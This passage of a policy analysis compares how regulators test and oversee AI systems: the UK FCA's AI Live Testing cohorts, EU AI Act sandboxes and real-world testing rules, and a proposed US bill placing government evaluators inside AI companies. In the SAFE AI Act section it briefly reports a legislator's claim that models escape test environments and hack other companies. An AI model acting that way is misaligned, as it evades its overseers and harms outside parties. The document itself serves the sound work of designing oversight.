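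Access is a harder problem than payment. Plants in Gujarat risked closure if they filed no audit, yet about 30% of those in the study filed none in a given year. AI developers mostly take part in outside assessments voluntarily and negotiate the terms. An assessor who publishes a harsh finding may not be given access to the next model, whoever pays. Central payment would therefore achieve little without a legal right of access.

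A skilled person working for the CMA already has that right. If the CMA later orders the audit of Google's opt-out that it first refused, it could pick the expert at random from an approved list, set the fee in advance, and ask a second expert to recheck a fifth of the findings.

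## Live testing run by regulators in UK finance and under the EU AI Act

Since October 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, insurers and other financial companies, has worked with volunteer firms that are testing AI systems on real customers. In the EU, the AI Act lets a company test certain high-risk systems on the public before launch, but only after an authority has had the chance to reject its plan. Both arrangements involve officials during the test, but their main purpose is to help companies launch products safely, and they were not designed to check whether a company has obeyed an order.

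### How the FCA picks its volunteers

The FCA calls its scheme AI Live Testing. Under the *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, a firm can apply if it has a well-developed prototype and plans to launch it within a few months. It must already have identified the system's main risks and done some testing, and it must be able to explain how it would measure those risks in live use. The AI must matter to a financial service, so a tool for a bank's personnel department may not qualify. The firm must also be willing to share its findings with the FCA and Advai, a London company that tests AI systems and acts as the FCA's technical partner.

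A panel of FCA staff chooses among the applicants. It wants large and small firms that together broadly represent the financial markets, and considers how novel each idea is and how it might benefit consumers. This is better than Google's selection of sites for its opt-out pilot, because the criteria are public and the firms being tested have no say in who else takes part. But the panel can choose only from firms that applied, and it rejects those that are badly prepared. Rejecting them protects customers but also excludes the firms most likely to show the FCA what goes wrong.

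Financial Planning Today's *FCA selects more firms for AI live testing* names the first group of firms, and Investment International's *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications* names the second. The uses in the table come from Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*.

| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
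| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows, UBS |
| Uses include | Helping customers to resolve debts, financial advice | Support for investors, explaining credit scores, payments made by AI agents, detecting money laundering, identity checks |

The FCA announced the second cohort as "eight new firms", but Scottish Widows, which belongs to Lloyds Banking Group, was in both cohorts. The 15 places therefore went to 14 firms.

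### What the FCA sees

Each firm first explains its system to the FCA and Advai. They then assess whether the firm's planned tests and monitoring address the risks it has identified. Finally, the firm runs the system with real customers, monitors it, and evaluates the findings with the FCA.

The FCA examines the whole system, including its input and output controls and the staff who supervise it. Testing the model alone would miss failures elsewhere in the service. For example, a bank's debt chatbot might correctly recognise that a customer needs to speak to a person, but the bank might have too few staff to take the call.

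However, the firm runs the live test itself, and the terms say only that the FCA "may ask" for monitoring information. They do not provide for the FCA or Advai to query the live system or pick records from its logs. The FCA probably learns a lot about how a firm plans to test, but it may see the results only as the firm presents them.

Some firms also know too little about their own systems. The FCA received 67 responses to its consultation on the scheme, and A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* reports that some respondents worried about the transparency of models bought from other companies. A bank that builds its chatbot on another developer's model may not know when or how that model changes, and so may be unable to tell the FCA. Companies that supply AI models to financial firms can apply to the scheme themselves, which would help if the large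 developers applied.

Advai is useful in this design because it gives the FCA technical help that the participating firms did not choose. It receives everything the firms send to the FCA, and its staff work on FCA laptops under confidentiality agreements. It has a possible conflict of interest, since it sells AI testing and a large bank could become a client, but this is much weaker than the conflict of an auditor in Gujarat hired by the factory being audited.

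### Guidance instead of immunity

Firms stay bound by the ordinary rules during the test. The FCA can give a firm individual guidance on how a rule applies, and can waive or modify a requirement where it thinks this appropriate. The terms contain no general protection from penalties for a firm that reveals a breach. The FCA can end a firm's participation at any time, for instance if the product has changed or turns out to be immature.

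The scheme does not cover auditing or certification, so a bank cannot present its participation as proof that its chatbot complies. The FCA also has no AI-specific standard to test against, because it has chosen to rely on its existing rules rather than add new ones for AI.

One of the scheme's aims is to speed up launches. In *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026), the FCA promises to help firms escape "POC paralysis", in which a proof of concept never becomes a product. To qualify, a firm's idea must also have the potential to contribute to economic growth. A regulator can reasonably want useful products to reach customers, but staff who have spent months helping a bank launch one may find it harder to conclude that the bank should withdraw it.

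### An evaluation postponed to 2027

No results from AI Live Testing were public in early December 2026. Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* gave spring 2026 as the date for an evaluation report. In its terms of January 2026, the FCA moved the date to the end of the year because testing can take months. It now expects to publish the report in the first quarter of 2027. In October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from the scheme.

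The FCA will evaluate whether the scheme met its objectives, and the findings will help determine whether it becomes permanent. Because the FCA will be judging its own work, its report would be more convincing if it said how many firms left and why. If the results omitted firms that the FCA had removed because their systems were immature, the remaining firms would look more successful than the group that started.

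If all 14 firms finished without a serious failure, that would still be weak evidence about the wider industry. For a random sample of 14 firms, the 95% upper bound on the share of firms with such a failure would be 19% (1 − 0.05^(1/14)). These firms are not a random sample, so the share among other firms could be higher.

### A test under the EU AI Act

The EU's rules are much more detailed. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if, for example, companies use it to rank job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies develop and test AI under a plan agreed with the regulator. Article 60 covers real-world tests outside a sandbox.

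Suppose a company wants to try out software that ranks job applications at a real employer. Before it can start, Article 60 requires several steps:

1. The company writes a testing plan and sends it to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices AI products in the country where the test will take place.
2. The authority approves or rejects the plan. If it does not reply within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
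3. The company registers the test in an EU database and receives an identification number. Tests in sensitive areas such as policing go into a section that the public cannot see.
4. The company and the employer agree on their roles and appoint qualified people to oversee the test.

The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The company can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Someone must be able to reverse or disregard the software's decisions, so an applicant it ranks last can still get the job.

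Article 61 requires each applicant to give informed consent before taking part, after learning what the test is for, how long it will last and how to have a decision reversed. Applicants can leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can ask the company to delete their personal data. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement where asking for consent would make the test impossible, provided the test does not harm the people involved.

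Inspectors can demand information and carry out unannounced inspections, on site or remotely. Article 76 of the EU AI Act also lets them order changes to a test, suspend it or end it if there is a serious incident or if they have reason to think the company has broken the conditions. These powers are stronger than the CMA's power to observe Google's tests, which the CMA gains only after Google has failed to cooperate.

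AI Act sandboxes offer companies two benefits that the FCA does not promise its volunteers. First, a company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, although it must still compensate anyone it harms. Second, the company receives a report on the results at the end, and the bodies that later assess the product must take the report into account in the company's favour.

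### Silence, consent and missing data

Automatic approval could become the weakest part of the EU system, because a test plan counts as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days. Suppose an authority has two reviewers, and each needs five working days to review a plan. In 30 days, or about 21 working days, they can review eight plans. If 20 companies apply in the same week, 12 can start testing before anyone has read their plans. A later inspection could still find a problem, but by then the company would be testing on real people. An understaffed authority could refuse any plan it has not had time to read before the deadline, but this would delay good tests too.

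The consent rule is easy to justify, because a bad decision about a job or a loan can do lasting damage. But it makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a bank tests software that decides on loans, and 30% of applicants agree to take part. They mostly have simple finances, and the software wrongly refuses 2% of them. If it would wrongly refuse 6% of the others, the error rate for all applicants is

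0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 6% = 4.8%

The bank would truthfully report 2%. Random assignment, as in the Chrome experiment, would not solve this, because the bank would still have no evidence about the 70% who refused.

The right to withdraw distorts the results in a similar way. If the software wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 participants, and 20 of those 50 withdraw and have their data deleted, the remaining records contain 30 errors among 980 people, or 3.1% instead of 5%. The bank can avoid this by keeping an anonymous count of errors as they happen. An authority that approves a testing plan should probably require this count, and a count of refusals and withdrawals.

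### Later deadlines, and few sandboxes so far

The EU changed the timetable in 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the amendments on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 27 July as the date they took effect. The table combines dates from SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*:

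| Change | Date |
|---|---|
| New provisions on real-world testing and access to sandboxes apply | 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for every member state to have a sandbox | 2 August 2027 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into products apply | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment gave member states another year beyond the original deadline of 2 August 2026 to set up national sandboxes. The European Parliament also wanted to allow real-world testing of high-risk AI in products covered by a further group of EU safety laws, including those on cars, aircraft and trains. More companies will get access to sandboxes, including an EU-level one, according to 1848's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*.

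Spain acted first, creating its sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, before the AI Act became law. It admitted 12 high-risk systems in 2025, and Spanish authorities have since drawn on this work to publish guides to complying with the Act. Danish authorities opened an AI sandbox in 2024 that at first dealt mainly with data protection. Companies elsewhere in the EU may have to wait until August 2027 for a sandbox.

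The new dates also weaken the reason to apply. Until December 2027, a company can put stand-alone recruitment software on the market without meeting the high-risk rules, so it has little reason to submit a plan, collect consent and accept inspections just to test it. Companies that apply before then are likely to be unusually cautious, or to want an authority's advice on the coming rules.

Article 60 also covers testing before a product goes on the market, whereas authorities usually order controls for products people already use. Google's publisher opt-out would not qualify in any case, because AI search is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An authority would need a separate legal basis to use this procedure for a mandated control, but it could copy the conditions, such as a plan submitted in advance, a public register of tests, and unannounced inspections.

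### What volunteers can tell a regulator

Firms that volunteer for testing are a misleading sample of their industry. Suppose 60 of 100 banks have good controls on their chatbots and 40 have weak ones. If 30% of the banks with good controls volunteer but only 5% of those with weak controls do, the regulator tests 18 banks with good controls and 2 with weak ones. It finds weak controls at 10% of the banks it tests, while the true share is 40%.

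A company under order has no choice about taking part, so self-selection is not a problem. The CMA, for example, can test Google directly when it wants to know about Google. But the company can choose to show its easiest product or most favourable month, because a bad result may bring a fine or another year of supervision. The regulator therefore needs to pick the products, users and dates itself, whereas with volunteers it needs to recruit firms that would not have applied.

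Firms that volunteer want guidance, which gives them a reason to describe their difficulties honestly. A bank that is unsure whether its chatbot is giving regulated advice will get a more useful answer from the FCA if it shares the questionable conversations. But the bank also knows that the FCA can punish it, and it can leave the scheme if the questions become uncomfortable.

A firm in a sandbox may also have money at stake. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), studied start-ups in the FCA's older sandbox, which opened in 2016 for financial products of all kinds. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. The study made use of differences in when firms joined, which is better than only comparing members with everyone else. But the FCA chose firms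 it found promising, so investors might have backed some of them anyway. Either way, a start-up that expects investors to notice its place in a sandbox has a reason to want to look good at the end of the test.

The FCA's own 2017 review of that sandbox was also encouraging. The FCA had accepted 50 of 146 applications in the first two rounds, and about 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first round were continuing towards a wider launch. So the sandbox helped firms move towards the market, or at least did not stop them. The 90% figure leaves out firms that never completed a test, and it is weak evidence that the products were good for customers.

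Failures among volunteers are more informative than successes. If well-prepared banks, with expert help and a regulator watching, cannot stop a chatbot from quoting the wrong interest rate, less careful banks probably cannot either. A regulator can also learn which measurements are practical and what they cost. This can help it set a limit on failure rates, which the NHTSA did not have when it judged Tesla's update. Suppose the FCA found that five volunteers could all measure how often their chatbots failed to pass a customer in financial difficulty to a member of staff, and that the rates ranged from 1% to 4%. It could then set a limit of, say, 3% in a later order, and a company could not easily argue that the rate was impossible to measure or the limit impossible to meet.

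Results from voluntary tests cannot show that an unwilling company has complied. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations made a similar argument about the most advanced AI to US Senate leaders. They wrote that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

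### Government evaluators inside AI companies

A group in the US Congress wants to go further and station government evaluators inside AI companies. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, followed by a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the evaluators would test models before a company deployed them, whether publicly or internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

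The bill's sponsors argue that companies should not police themselves. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says companies write their own rules while their models escape from test environments and hack other companies. Maloy says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work".

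The practical case for embedding evaluators is also strong. An evaluator who works at a company all year can notice a failed test that nobody reported or a safety filter that an engineer switched off, while an auditor who visits for a month sees the model and the documents the company has prepared for the visit. Outsiders also can't check some of the draft's proposed controls by querying a public chatbot. For example, the government could limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow or require a certain level of human oversight of its research.

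Government evaluators may also be easier to organise than a new private industry. Only about five companies develop the most advanced models, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that at this scale the government could assess them faster and more independently than private assessors. The paper was commenting on a different proposal, to have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate models before release. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. As with the EU's 30-day rule, the safeguard would depend on how well the authority was staffed.

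Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to apply. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. A White House body called the SI Force has told the leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If the companies choose and pay these auditors themselves, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as those in Gujarat.

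Government pay removes that reason to side with the company, but embedded evaluators may come to do so for other reasons. They eat lunch with the company's engineers and depend on them for explanations. After a year, they may share the engineers' view of which risks are serious. They may also hope to work at the company, since AI companies pay far more than the government does.

Examiners who work inside a company may come to side with it. US bank supervisors have long placed examiners in the offices of the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found a culture of deference to the banks, and one person he interviewed had seen examiners begin to take the bank's side within three weeks. The review covered one institution and relied largely on interviews, so it cannot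 show how often embedded examiners become lenient or whether visiting examiners would have done better. But it is plausible that working inside a company has this effect, and nothing about AI companies makes it less likely.

Rotation is the usual remedy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits inspectors stationed at reactors to seven years at one site. Seven years is probably too long at an AI company, if three weeks can be enough to influence an examiner. But frequent moves waste expertise. An evaluator who needs six months to understand a company's systems would spend half of a one-year posting learning, but only a sixth of a three-year posting.

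Rechecks like those in Gujarat would allow longer postings. A second team that has never worked at the company could repeat a random fifth of the embedded evaluators' tests, with the same access and model version, to see whether the embedded team's results were consistently more favourable.
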